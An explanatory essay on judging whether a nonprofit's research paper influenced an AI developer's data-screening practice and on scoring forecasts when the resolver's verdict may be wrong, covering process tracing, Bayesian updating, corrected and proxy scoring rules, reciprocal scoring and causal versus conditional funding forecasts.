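Some witnesses may adjust their answers to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Academics might prefer to say that a famous paper influenced them. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested for this in the supplement to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*. They showed a random 15% of their survey respondents how many citations each reference had. This did not detectably change how much influence the respondents reported, so the bias was probably small. But those academics had little at stake, unlike an engineer describing an employer's product.

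The nonprofit would benefit from a finding that its paper influenced the developer, and the developer might prefer a finding that it didn't. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, explain why testimony from interested people is weak evidence even when it is true. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one of the nonprofit's authors would say the developer used the paper if it had, and a 60% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Testimony is much more convincing when it comes from an engineer who credits the paper even though their employer would rather look original. If there is a 50% chance that an engineer would do that when the paper had contributed, and a 5% chance when it hadn't, the ratio is 10.

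Both sides may also sincerely overestimate their own contributions. Hollins and colleagues cite research in which people estimated their own share of joint work, including students and supervisors who had worked on a thesis together. Collaborators' estimates often added up to more than 100%.

### An interview protocol

A few precautions make these errors less likely or easier to notice.

- Choose an interviewer who did not make the forecast and does not know what it was. Otherwise the interviewer may press harder for one answer.
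- Hold the interviews soon after the adoption becomes public. If the panel waits until its deadline in June 2028, it will be asking about reading that the engineers did more than two years earlier.
- Talk separately to several people, such as the engineer who wrote the first version, the manager who approved it, the author of the model report and somebody who has since left the company. Ask whether they have discussed their answers with each other.
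- Begin with an open question, such as "How did this screen come about?", before naming any research. An engineer who brings up the nonprofit's paper unprompted gives stronger evidence than one who agrees that it was useful.
- Establish dates before asking about causes. Find out when the team first discussed a screen, settled the design and ran the code, and ask for a document that supports each date.
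- Then ask about several papers in the same words. Include the nonprofit's paper, the one the developer cited, and one that came out too late to have helped. If a witness says that the late paper was important, trust the other answers less.
- Ask last what would have happened without the paper. Request a range of dates and the reasons for it, not a yes or no.

The questions about other papers also protect against the interviewer's own preferences, because an interviewer who asks only about the nonprofit will miss other influences. *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) warns that evaluators tend to investigate their favoured organisation's contacts with the adopter more thoroughly than anyone else's.

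### Testing an explanation against the traces it would leave

Process tracing, the method in Oxfam GB's protocol, is a way to explain a single event by looking for the traces each possible explanation would have left. Political scientists developed it, and evaluators of aid projects later took it up. They sort evidence into four kinds of test.

- A *hoop test* looks for something that would almost certainly exist if the explanation were true. If it is missing, the explanation is probably wrong.
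- A *smoking-gun test* looks for something that would almost never exist unless the explanation were true. Finding it is strong support, but failing to find it means little.
- A *doubly decisive test* does both jobs.
- A *straw in the wind* is only weak evidence either way.

The next table gives an example of each from the developer. The probabilities are invented, and the last two columns show the likelihood ratios they imply.

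| What the panel looks for | Test | Chance of finding it if the paper contributed | Chance if it did not | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody on the team saw the paper, or work based on it, before settling the design | Hoop | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| The developer's word list repeats the nonprofit's odd misspellings | Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| A full design history traces the word-list idea to the paper | Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |
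| An engineer attended a conference where the nonprofit presented its method | Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Befani and Mayne suggest starting with the hoop tests, which can quickly rule out some explanations. If nobody at the developer had seen the paper or anything based on it, there is no need to compare word lists.

*Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2016) puts explicit probabilities on such tests, applying the method to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana that Oxfam had evaluated by ordinary process tracing in January 2013. Befani's 2020 article works through a case closer to the developer's, in which one organisation's publication may have shaped another's strategy. Matching passages of text have a 50% chance of appearing if the publication shaped the strategy and a 5% chance if it didn't, so finding them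 raises the probability of influence from 50% to 91%. Broadly similar content has chances of 95% and 50%, so finding it raises the probability only to 66%. Its absence would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability from 50% to 9%.

All of these probabilities are judgements, and a biased evaluator can choose convenient ones, though critics can see and dispute them. Befani expects evaluators to underestimate how often the evidence would turn up if their preferred explanation were false, perhaps because they have forgotten a rival publication. If the chance of matching text appearing without any influence were 15% rather than 5%, finding it would raise the probability of influence to 77% instead of 91%.

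The method can also take a lot of work. CARE International's *Avoiding the data trap blog 3* describes a project with 14 parts to its explanation and 61 pieces of evidence to look for. Rick Davies, an evaluator who recommends the method, worries that it is hard to explain to non-specialists, who then have to take the evaluator's word for the result. A panel could reasonably limit the arithmetic to the three or four pieces of evidence that matter most.

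According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, process tracing explains how a cause produced an effect but does not estimate the net effect, so it can't show how much difference the research made. The misspellings would show that the developer used the nonprofit's list, but not whether the developer could have written an equally good one in a week.

### Contribution analysis

The evaluator John Mayne introduced contribution analysis in 1999 as a practical way to account for a programme's performance, mainly from existing monitoring data. He later developed it into a way to judge what complex programmes had contributed when an experiment was impractical. An evaluator using the method first writes down a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which the programme should have produced the result, along with the assumptions behind each step and the other factors that might explain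 the result. They then gather existing evidence on each step, draft an account of what the programme contributed, collect new evidence on its weakest points and revise the account.

For the nonprofit's paper, the chain might have five steps: the paper appears, an engineer reads it, the team puts its idea into a design, a manager approves the design, and the developer screens the training data of a model that customers can use. The March 2027 report supports the last step. The second and third steps are the weakest, so the panel should focus its interviews on them. A rival chain would start from the team's own earlier work, and the panel should test it just as hard.

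Mayne considers it reasonable to conclude that the programme contributed if the evidence supports every step and the evaluator has accounted for the other factors. He did not base this conclusion on a comparison with what would have happened without the programme. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) reports that people who commission evaluations still often ask how much a programme contributed, a question the method does not readily answer. It also describes the method as expensive. Two experienced users said they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions at a time.

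Contribution analysis gives little guidance on how strong each piece of evidence is, so Befani and Mayne combine it with process tracing. The panel uses the causal chain from contribution analysis to decide where to look for evidence, then applies process-tracing tests to judge how much it can conclude from what it finds.

### What large retrospective studies found

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense used methods like these on a large scale in Project Hindsight, where teams of scientists and engineers traced the research behind 20 weapons systems. Sherwin and Isenson (1967) reported that the teams identified about 700 contributions, of which 91% were advances in technology and 9% were scientific research. Only 0.3% of the contributions came from research that had no practical aim.

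Critics objected that the teams had mostly looked back no more than about 20 years, too short a time for basic science to show its value. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a rival study, TRACES (1968). It followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back about 50 years, and attributed roughly 70% of the key events to research without a practical mission. Both studies showed that investigators could trace particular contributions, but their percentages depended heavily on which innovations they chose, how far back they looked and what they counted, all of which differed between the two.

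UK universities have since produced smaller histories, submitting nearly 7,000 impact case studies to the 2014 national research assessment. Panels rated 44% of the impact as outstanding. Many case studies included statements from the companies or public bodies that had used the research. They documented many routes by which research reaches users, but they can't show how often research has an influence, because universities chose their most favourable examples and wrote the accounts themselves, with funding at stake. Critics also complained about the expense of the impact submissions, which RAND Europe estimated at about £55 million.

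An adoption forecast avoids one of these problems, because the question writer picks the research before anyone knows whether it succeeded. The panel still has to choose how far back to look. If it stops at the nonprofit's paper, it may overlook an older source that both the nonprofit and the developer used.

### Why dated records are better than memories

Programmers save their work in *commits*, which are recorded changes to code with a date and an author. Before writing much code, they may circulate a design document that explains what they plan to build and why. These records are usually better evidence than an interview in 2028, because the programmers wrote them before anybody asked where the idea came from. Later success and months spent improving the idea can't change a design document from 2026.

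Records are especially good for establishing the order of events. If a design document describes the word list in November 2025 and the nonprofit's paper did not circulate until January 2026, the paper can't have been the source of the idea. If the word list first appears in a February revision, beside a comment that links to the paper, that is strong evidence that the idea came from the paper.

Commit dates can mislead. Git, the program most software teams use to record commits, takes its dates from the engineer's own computer, and the engineer can change them. A team may discuss an idea for weeks before anyone writes code, and a draft of the paper may have reached the developer before publication. A first commit soon after publication could also be a coincidence. The panel should check commit dates against the company's server logs and ask for messages and meeting notes from the weeks before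 the first commit.

Outsiders seldom see developers' internal records. Design documents can reveal how a developer trains its models, and lawyers may worry about what else is in them. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post based partly on conversations with current and former employees, concludes that leading AI companies also keep at least some safety research internal. It cites a former OpenAI employee who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished, and a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. The post suggests that companies withhold some work for commercial reasons, and that some goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

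The same post cites a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. That makes private messages more valuable to the panel, since an idea that spread in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

A developer is more likely to agree to a narrow request. The panel could ask for the dated history of one screen and let one member read it on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The panel should specify which kinds of records it wants before the developer looks through them, because a developer that chooses which documents to show could release the November notes and leave out the February comment.

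### Combining the evidence

Suppose the panel starts with a 40% probability that the nonprofit's paper contributed, based on how often other people would have invented such a screen. It then considers three pieces of evidence. The model report does not cite the paper. An engineer says, "We had already started." The company's records show that the first commit came in March 2026, two months after the paper.

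The engineer's statement is more likely if the paper played no part, but an engineer who used the paper might also say it, either because it is true or because they misremember. An early commit is more likely if the paper contributed, because a team working from it would probably begin within a few months, while an independent team could have begun at any time, including before publication. The numbers below are illustrative.

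| Evidence | Probability if the paper contributed | Probability if it did not | Ratio | Updated probability of a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 40% |
| No citation | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 30% |
| "We had already started" | 45% | 75% | 0.6 | 20% |
| First commit within three months after publication | 45% | 20% | 2.25 | 36% |

The calculation uses odds. A probability of 40% is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, and

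0.667 × 0.63 × 0.6 × 2.25 = 0.567.

Dividing 0.567 by 1.567 converts the odds back to a probability of 36%. Without access to the commit, the panel's estimate would have been 20%.

The panel can also calculate how strong further evidence would have to be to change its verdict. With the odds now at 0.567, passing 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1/0.567, or 1.76. Learning that an engineer had attended the nonprofit's talk, with a ratio of 1.5, would not be enough. Finding the nonprofit's misspellings in the developer's word list, with a ratio of 20, would raise the probability to 92%.

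### When the pieces of evidence are connected

As with several missing citations, multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the paper contributed and when it didn't. In Befani's example, one interview with a ratio of 1.5 raises a probability of 50% only to 60%, but ten independent ones raise it to 98%. If the ten witnesses had agreed on their story beforehand, their interviews would give the panel little more evidence than one.

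A panel can also count the same evidence more than once when it interviews a developer's engineers. If three engineers say they had already started, and the panel multiplies the odds by 0.6 for each of them, its estimate falls from 40% to 13%. If all three are repeating what their manager told them, the panel should multiply only once, which gives 29%.

The three pieces of evidence in the table may also be connected. Suppose the engineer who gave the interview also wrote the report's section on the screen. An engineer who wrongly remembered the idea as the team's own would neither cite the paper nor credit it in the interview. If the paper contributed but the report didn't cite it, the chance of hearing "we had already started" might then be 70% rather than 45%. The chance is 75% if the paper did not contribute, so the ratio is 0.93 and the statement adds almost no evidence beyond the missing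 citation. The final probability that the paper contributed rises from 36% to 47%.

The date of the first commit may also conflict with the engineer's account. If the paper did not contribute and the team had started before January, the first commit should usually be older than the paper. Suppose that only 10%, rather than 20%, of independent teams whose engineers say they had already started would have a first commit in the three months after publication. The ratio for the commit then doubles to 4.5. The final probability is 53% with this change alone and 64% with both changes.

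The panel would therefore answer no at 36% or 47% and yes at 53% or 64%, all from the same three facts. Befani recommends treating connected evidence as a single package and asking how likely the whole package is under each explanation. With both changes, the panel would expect all three facts together 19% of the time if the paper had contributed and 7% of the time if it hadn't. The package is then evidence for a contribution, whereas treating the facts as independent made them weak evidence against one.

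The panel could settle which calculation to use by asking the engineer two more questions: who wrote the report, and what "started" meant. If someone other than the engineer wrote it, and "started" referred to planning meetings that would not have produced any commits, the three facts are close enough to independent for the panel to keep its 36%.

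## Scoring a forecast when the verdict may be wrong

The panel answers no at 36%, so by its own estimate there is a 36% chance that it is wrong. In the forecaster's original question, "because of the paper" here means that the paper contributed. The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, but if the paper did contribute, the score should have been 0.16.

A single wrong verdict is bad luck for one forecaster. But when a resolver keeps making the same kind of mistake, forecasters score best by predicting the verdict rather than the truth, and the resolver's error rates determine how much those two predictions differ.

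### Predicting the verdict instead of the truth

Suppose a resolver who sees only public documents has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. Of the adoptions that the research truly influenced, the resolver marks 60% yes and misses the rest. Of all other cases, the resolver correctly marks 90% no and wrongly marks 10% yes. If the probability of influence is p, the probability of a yes verdict is

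0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p.

Someone who believes that influence is 60% likely should therefore report 40%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for reporting 60%. Even a forecaster who is certain that the paper contributed should report only 60%, and one who is certain that it didn't should report 10%. The best report matches the forecaster's belief only when that belief is 20%.

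Forecasters who report the chance of influence anyway will look overconfident. If their probabilities are exactly right, questions they gave 90% will get a yes verdict 55% of the time, and questions they gave 5% will get one 12.5% of the time, so both forecasts will seem too extreme. Forecasters who predict the verdict will look perfectly calibrated, even though the 40% they report is not the chance of influence.

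Errors in the verdicts can also reverse a ranking. If the true probability is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% has a better expected score against the truth than a rival who honestly says 40%, 0.24 to 0.28 (lower is better). When both are scored against the verdicts, the rival has the better expected score by the same margin.

### Correcting the score

Machine learning has the same problem when some training examples are labelled wrongly. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) adjusts the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, so that on average it equals what it would have been with correct labels. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2022) uses the same formula to score forecasts.

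The correction replaces the two Brier scores with two new ones, Y after a yes verdict and N after a no verdict. If the paper contributed, the verdict is yes 60% of the time, and the average score should be the 0.16 that a 60% forecast deserves. If the paper did not contribute, the verdict is yes 10% of the time, and the average should be 0.36. This gives two equations:

0.6Y + 0.4N = 0.16

0.1Y + 0.9N = 0.36

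The solution is Y = 0 and N = 0.40. In general, let s be the sensitivity, c the specificity, and B₁ = (1 − p)² and B₀ = p² the ordinary Brier scores for yes and no, where p is now the forecast. Then

Y = (cB₁ − (1 − s)B₀) / (s + c − 1)

N = (sB₀ − (1 − c)B₁) / (s + c − 1).

For the 60% forecast, Y = (0.9 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.36) / 0.5 = 0, and N = (0.6 × 0.36 − 0.1 × 0.16) / 0.5 = 0.40.

The formula raises the penalty for a no from 0.36 to 0.40, even though the no might be mistaken. It compensates by giving a forecaster who expected influence a better score for each yes, because this resolver returns too few yes verdicts.

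| Forecast | Brier score, yes | Brier score, no | Corrected score, yes | Corrected score, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.63 | 0.97 |

A corrected score can be negative, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out, although a Brier score cannot. Corrected scores make sense only as averages over many questions, so a score of −0.63 on a single question doesn't mean that the forecaster did better than a perfect forecast.

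Someone who believes 60% now gets the best average score by reporting 60%, and the forecaster with the true probability again beats the rival by an average of 0.24 to 0.28.

The disadvantage is extra noise. The gap between the two possible scores grows by a factor of 1/(s + c − 1), which here doubles it from 0.20 to 0.40. If v is the probability of a yes verdict, the variance that Liu and colleagues derive is

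v(1 − v)(B₁ − B₀)² / (s + c − 1)².

With v = 0.4, this variance is 0.038 for the 60% forecast, compared with 0.0096 for a Brier score based on the truth. An average of corrected scores therefore needs about four times as many forecasts to be equally precise. If s + c equals 1, the resolver is just as likely to say yes without influence as with it, and no formula can recover anything from the verdicts.

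A simpler method gives the same ranking of forecasters who have answered the same questions, and it never produces a negative score. The scorer asks for the probability of influence, p, converts it into a probability of a yes verdict with 0.1 + 0.5p, and calculates an ordinary Brier score. The ranking is the same because differences between corrected scores are four times as large as differences between these scores, whether the verdict is yes or no. For example, a 60% forecast becomes 40% and a 90% forecast becomes 55%. After a yes, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.2025, a difference of 0.1575, while their corrected scores differ by 0.63.

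### Where the error rates could come from

Both versions need the resolver's sensitivity and specificity, which nobody is likely to know. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck in applying such corrections to noisy labels. *Replication Markets* (2020) used surrogate scores for forecasts on questions that might never resolve, and it describes finding a stand-in for the truth with known error rates as the remaining challenge.

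An audit could provide rough figures. Suppose some developers open their records on 20 adoptions that outside research influenced, and a resolver who sees only the public documents identifies 12 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 0.6, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be as low as 0.4 or as high as 0.8. If the scorer uses 0.6 and the true sensitivity is 0.8, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% does best by reporting 84%. If the true sensitivity is 0.4, the same forecaster does best by reporting 36%. Developers who agree to an audit may also be unusually generous with credit, so the estimate could be too high for other developers.

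Correct average rates aren't enough if a forecaster can tell when the resolver is more likely to make a mistake. Liu and colleagues prove that their score is proper if, given the truth, the verdict is independent of the forecaster's information. That condition often fails in adoption forecasting. Suppose half of the influenced adoptions happen at open developers, where the resolver's sensitivity is 0.9, and half at secretive ones, where it is 0.3. The average is still 0.6. But a forecaster who believes that influence is 60% likely, and knows which kind of developer is involved, gets the best expected score by reporting 96% for the open one and 24% for the secretive one. The scorer therefore needs separate rates for each kind of developer.

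Liu and colleagues also show how to estimate error rates without any true answers. They use one forecaster's report as a noisy verdict on another's. Across many similar questions, they measure how often one forecaster's report points to yes, how often two forecasters' reports both do, and how often three forecasters' reports all do. From these three frequencies, the scorer can calculate both error rates and the overall share of true yeses, as long as they know whether that share is above or below half. Otherwise, they couldn't tell the group from one that reported everything backwards, because both would produce the same frequencies.

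The researchers tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts and judgements. In nine of them, its scores correlated with the real Brier scores at above 0.8. It was less good at identifying the best forecasters, since only 40% of those it placed in the top tenth belonged there. The largest set averaged 1,301 forecasts per question, and the method became less accurate when the researchers kept only four or five forecasts for each question.

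A scorer might try the same method with three resolvers, but their reports must be independent given the truth. Resolvers who read the same public documents will miss the same uncredited copying. Suppose the research influenced 60% of adoptions, but all three resolvers say yes for the same 40% and no for the rest. The equations would then estimate the true share at 40% and the resolvers' error rates at zero.

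### Scoring against the panel's probability

A panel that publishes its probability gives the scorer another option. Instead of turning 36% into a no, the scorer can treat the answer as a yes with probability q = 0.36 and take the expected Brier score of the forecast p:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

For p = 0.60, this is 0.0576 + 0.2304 = 0.288. Only the first term, the squared difference between the two probabilities, measures disagreement between the forecaster and the panel. The second comes from the panel's own uncertainty and is the same for every forecaster.

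A rival who said 30% scores 0.0036 + 0.2304 = 0.234, which is 0.054 better than the 60% forecaster. Scored against a plain no, the rival would have won by 0.27, five times as much, even though the evidence left the panel quite unsure. Using the probability also avoids sudden jumps in the score when the panel revises its estimate. If a second look at the first commit raised the estimate from 36% to 53%, the verdict would change from no to yes and the 60% forecaster's Brier score would drop from 0.36 to 0.16. Scored against the probability, the same forecast would drop only from 0.288 to 0.254.

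A cut-off at 50% also distorts what forecasters report. Suppose a forecaster believes that influence is 60% likely but sees a 90% chance that thin evidence will leave the panel's probability below 50%. They should report 10% if they are scored on the panel's verdict. If they are scored against the panel's probability instead, they should report the average value they expect it to take, which might be close to their real belief.

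In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved that squared distance from a substitute probability is strictly proper exactly when the substitute is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability. The panel doesn't have to be right in any particular case. If the true probability is 60%, and the panel is equally likely to end at 90% or at 30%, the best report is the panel's average, which is also 60%. But if the panel undervalues private evidence and averages 45% in such cases, the best report is 45%, and forecasters are again predicting the resolver's mistakes.

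If the panel finds almost no evidence, it will stay near its starting estimate of 40%, and anyone who forecast 40% will get a nearly perfect squared distance. The scorer should therefore report both the squared distance and the panel's uncertainty. Here the uncertainty is 0.23, close to its maximum of 0.25, so comparing forecasts by distance mainly shows who shared the panel's starting assumptions.

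### Scoring against other forecasters

When there is no panel, or its answer is years away, a scorer can compare forecasters with one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), forecasters with good records work in two separate groups, and each earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If the other group is trying hard to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess at its median should be their own best guess at the truth.

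Other strategies can work just as well. If all forecasters expect the others to answer zero, answering zero wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, this strategy stops working if the forecasters know that at least one of them will do the research properly and expect everyone who does so to reach the same answer.

Their first experiment tested whether the method motivates people as well as scoring against real outcomes does. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told that bonus winners would be chosen by Brier score, by closeness to a panel of expert forecasters (the reciprocal group), or by a random draw (the control group). On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the Brier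 group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The Brier and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of predictions, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

These results are good evidence about effort on short-term questions, where forecasters could look up recent figures, but weaker evidence about questions on which the experts might be wrong.

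The second study came closer to that problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 that year, with and without various policies. The teams did not communicate, yet their estimates of how many lives each policy would save had a rank correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths without new policies was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Anyone who had predicted 379,000 would have been almost exactly right, but the scoring would have penalised them for being far from the other forecasters' median.

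One miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because the actual figure was near the 75th percentile of their predictions. But it shows how an error can survive when the score measures only agreement. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but a mistake that most people share remains in the median, and recruiting more people who have read the same papers would not remove it. Suppose research influences 30% of one kind of adoption, but most forecasters underestimate independent invention and say about 60%. Someone who correctly says 30% has a squared distance of 0.09 from the median, while those who make the common error score better, with a distance of almost zero.

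Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using what only they know. A forecaster who has heard privately that the developer's engineers worked from the nonprofit's paper can expect a better score by ignoring this if the other group hasn't heard it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when it is confidential within one company. In an anonymous survey after the second study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

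Witkowski and colleagues tested a related method on forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. They scored each person against the average forecast after moving it further from 50%, because separate forecasters who lean the same way usually have more evidence between them than any one of them has. An average of m became m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), so 60% became 69%.

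They then used the method to pick the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs. With 30 questions, it was right an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, it did slightly better than those scores, probably because one surprising event can dominate a short record. This is encouraging for adoption forecasters, who have short records, but the tournament averaged almost 60 forecasters per question.

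In a small group, the scorer should compare each person's forecast with the average of the others' forecasts. If three people say 60%, 30% and 30%, the first is 30 points from the average of the other two but 20 points from the average of all three. Including the first person's own forecast in the average would reduce the squared distance from 0.09 to 0.04.

A better-informed comparison would help more than a larger one. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which people forecast in turn, seeing the earlier forecasts. The market stops at random and pays most participants by how close their forecasts were to the last one, which can draw on the most information. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives a reason to doubt a simpler idea, settling an ordinary market at its own final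 price, because that price need not be tied to the truth. It describes a replication project that settled its markets this way after the replications took too long. The traders had expected real outcomes to settle the markets when they made their predictions, so their success is weak evidence of how traders would behave if they knew the rule in advance.

### Choosing a method

Corrected scores suit a large set of similar questions with a consistent resolver and an audit. A funder tracking 200 adoptions through public documents could use them if it had the records to audit a few dozen. For a single adoption that a panel has examined closely, scoring the forecast against the panel's probability is better, if the panel is independent and has published its reasoning.

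A scorer should not correct the panel's 36% for low sensitivity. The panel already took into account that developers often leave out citations, so the correction would count those omissions twice.

Comparing a forecast with those of other forecasters is most useful as a temporary score, or when the question is whether developers would have done the same thing without the research, which even complete records may not settle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for similarly hard questions, including how much a measure would change a risk. The score should be labelled "agreement with other forecasters", or something similar, so that nobody mistakes it for accuracy. When a panel later gives its own probability, a score based on that probability should replace the temporary one.

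If the question writer asked about adoption separately, that forecast needs only an ordinary Brier score.

### When the forecaster is also the resolver

In a small organisation, the person who made the forecast may be the only one with time to check it. None of these methods works well in that case, even if that person is honest.

The panel's three pieces of evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of 0.85, which lowered its estimate from 40% to 36%. A forecaster who started at 60% and applied the same ratio would go from odds of 1.5 to 1.28, or 56%. That would change the verdict from no to yes, lower the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.16, and lower the squared distance between the forecast and the final estimate from 0.058 to about 0.002. The arithmetic is correct, but the evidence was too weak to move anyone far from their starting estimate, so the forecast would be scored mostly against itself.

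Strong evidence reduces the problem. If the nonprofit's misspellings turned up in the developer's word list, the panel would reach 92% and the forecaster 96%.

A less honest forecaster could do even better by choosing a final probability equal to the forecast, which gives a perfect zero when the score is the squared distance between them. Correcting for known error rates can't fix this, because the errors now depend on the forecast. Having a copy of the language model that made the forecast judge the outcome doesn't help either, because both copies probably share the same assumptions about how often developers invent things independently.

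It is best to have the verdict decided by someone who hasn't been told the forecast. If nobody is available, then before making the forecast, the forecaster can write down a starting probability based on rates of independent invention. After the deadline, they should publish both the likelihood ratio and the final probability. A reader who thinks 40% was a fairer starting point can combine it with the likelihood ratio of 0.85 to get 36%.

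## Forecasting adoption with and without the research

The panel needed interviews, internal records and several debatable probabilities to judge a single adoption, and still ended at 36%. A forecaster can avoid judging individual cases by estimating the probability that at least one of the five developers will be using a screen like the nonprofit's by the end of 2027, once assuming the paper appears and once assuming it never does. The difference between the two estimates is the effect the forecaster expects the paper to have.

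In the earlier example with adoption rates of 70% and 50%, the difference is 20 percentage points regardless of how many of the adopters needed the research.

Both forecasts count any similar screen, wherever the idea came from, so the resolver only has to find out whether a developer uses one. An adoption that would have happened without the research counts in both forecasts, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

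However, only one of the two futures, or branches, ever happens. A funder therefore cannot observe the difference between them for a single project and can estimate it only by comparing groups of projects.

### What a funding difference measures

Across FutureSearch's 18 projects, the average probability of uptake rose from 33% with no donation to 47% with a full one. The table shows three of the projects.

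| Project | Full donation | Probability with nothing | With part | With all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% | 31 points |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% | 16 points |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 25% ($500,000) | 31% | 10 points |

Transluce's 10 points are a forecast of what one donor's money would change, which is not the same as what the research would change. The 21% doesn't describe a world without the research, because Transluce already has a working tool and other funders may pay if this donor doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that others would cover the full amount, with the same result. If *u* is the probability of uptake with no new money from anybody, then

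0.5 × 31% + 0.5 × *u* = 21%,

so *u* is 11%. The money would then make a difference of 20 points, although this donor's decision makes a difference of only 10. The donor needs the smaller number to decide whether to give, but it understates how much the funded work matters.

The outcome also counts only credited use of Transluce's own tools. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a similar tool, Inspect Scout. If a donation led a developer to switch from Inspect Scout to Transluce's Docent and mention it publicly, that would count towards the outcome, even though the developer would have had a comparable tool anyway. If the question covered any such tool, the probability might be 80% without the donation and 82% with it, a difference of 2 points instead of 10.

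### Funding is also a sign of quality

A forecast of adoption "if the project gets funding" can mean two things. A *conditional forecast* is the probability of adoption given that the project turns out to have funding. A *causal forecast* is the probability of adoption if somebody funds the project regardless of what they think of it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight writes these as P(A|B) and P(A|do(B)), and illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer and thinner, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk only a little, if at all.

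Funders try to pick good projects, so funding is evidence of quality. Suppose half the proposals are strong and half are weak, and the funder supports 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones. Suppose also that a grant raises the chance of adoption by 10 points for both kinds, from 30% to 40% for strong proposals and from 10% to 20% for weak ones. Adoption follows 36% of the funded proposals and 14% of the others. A forecaster who gives those two numbers has made perfect conditional forecasts, but the 22-point difference between them is more than twice the grant's 10-point effect.

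FutureSearch asks for causal forecasts. When it gave the same task to an off-the-shelf AI agent, it also included the causal wording, because agents otherwise tend to imagine a world where the project has been funded and reason from there.

The two kinds of forecast can rank options differently. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. People bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. A trader who expects B's bias to become public before the organiser chooses should pay more for B than for A. If B always lands heads, the bet wins, and if it always lands tails, its price will fall below A's and the trader will get a refund. When a user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, traders pushed B's price to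 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to make decisions, accepts that prices are badly biased in this example. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he blames the order of events, in which somebody decides only after traders have set a price and new information has arrived. A funder who interviews applicants after collecting forecasts creates the same order. Hanson's remedy is to let people with inside information trade and to announce the decision's timing just beforehand. For grants, this would mean showing forecasters the interview notes and collecting their forecasts last. That should remove much of the bias, but only if the notes contain everything that influences the funder. Hanson mentions that deciding at random also solves the problem, and this works whatever the funder knows.

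### When the forecasts decide the grant

A forecaster who understands the causal question may still have a reason to answer it dishonestly. Suppose a funder will support whichever of two proposals has the higher forecast, and will score only that proposal's forecast. The forecaster believes proposal A has a 50% chance of adoption if funded and proposal B has a 25% chance if funded.

If the forecaster is honest, A wins the grant and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, B wins and the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19, which is better. The funder then supports the worse proposal, and nobody ever checks the false 20% because A isn't funded.

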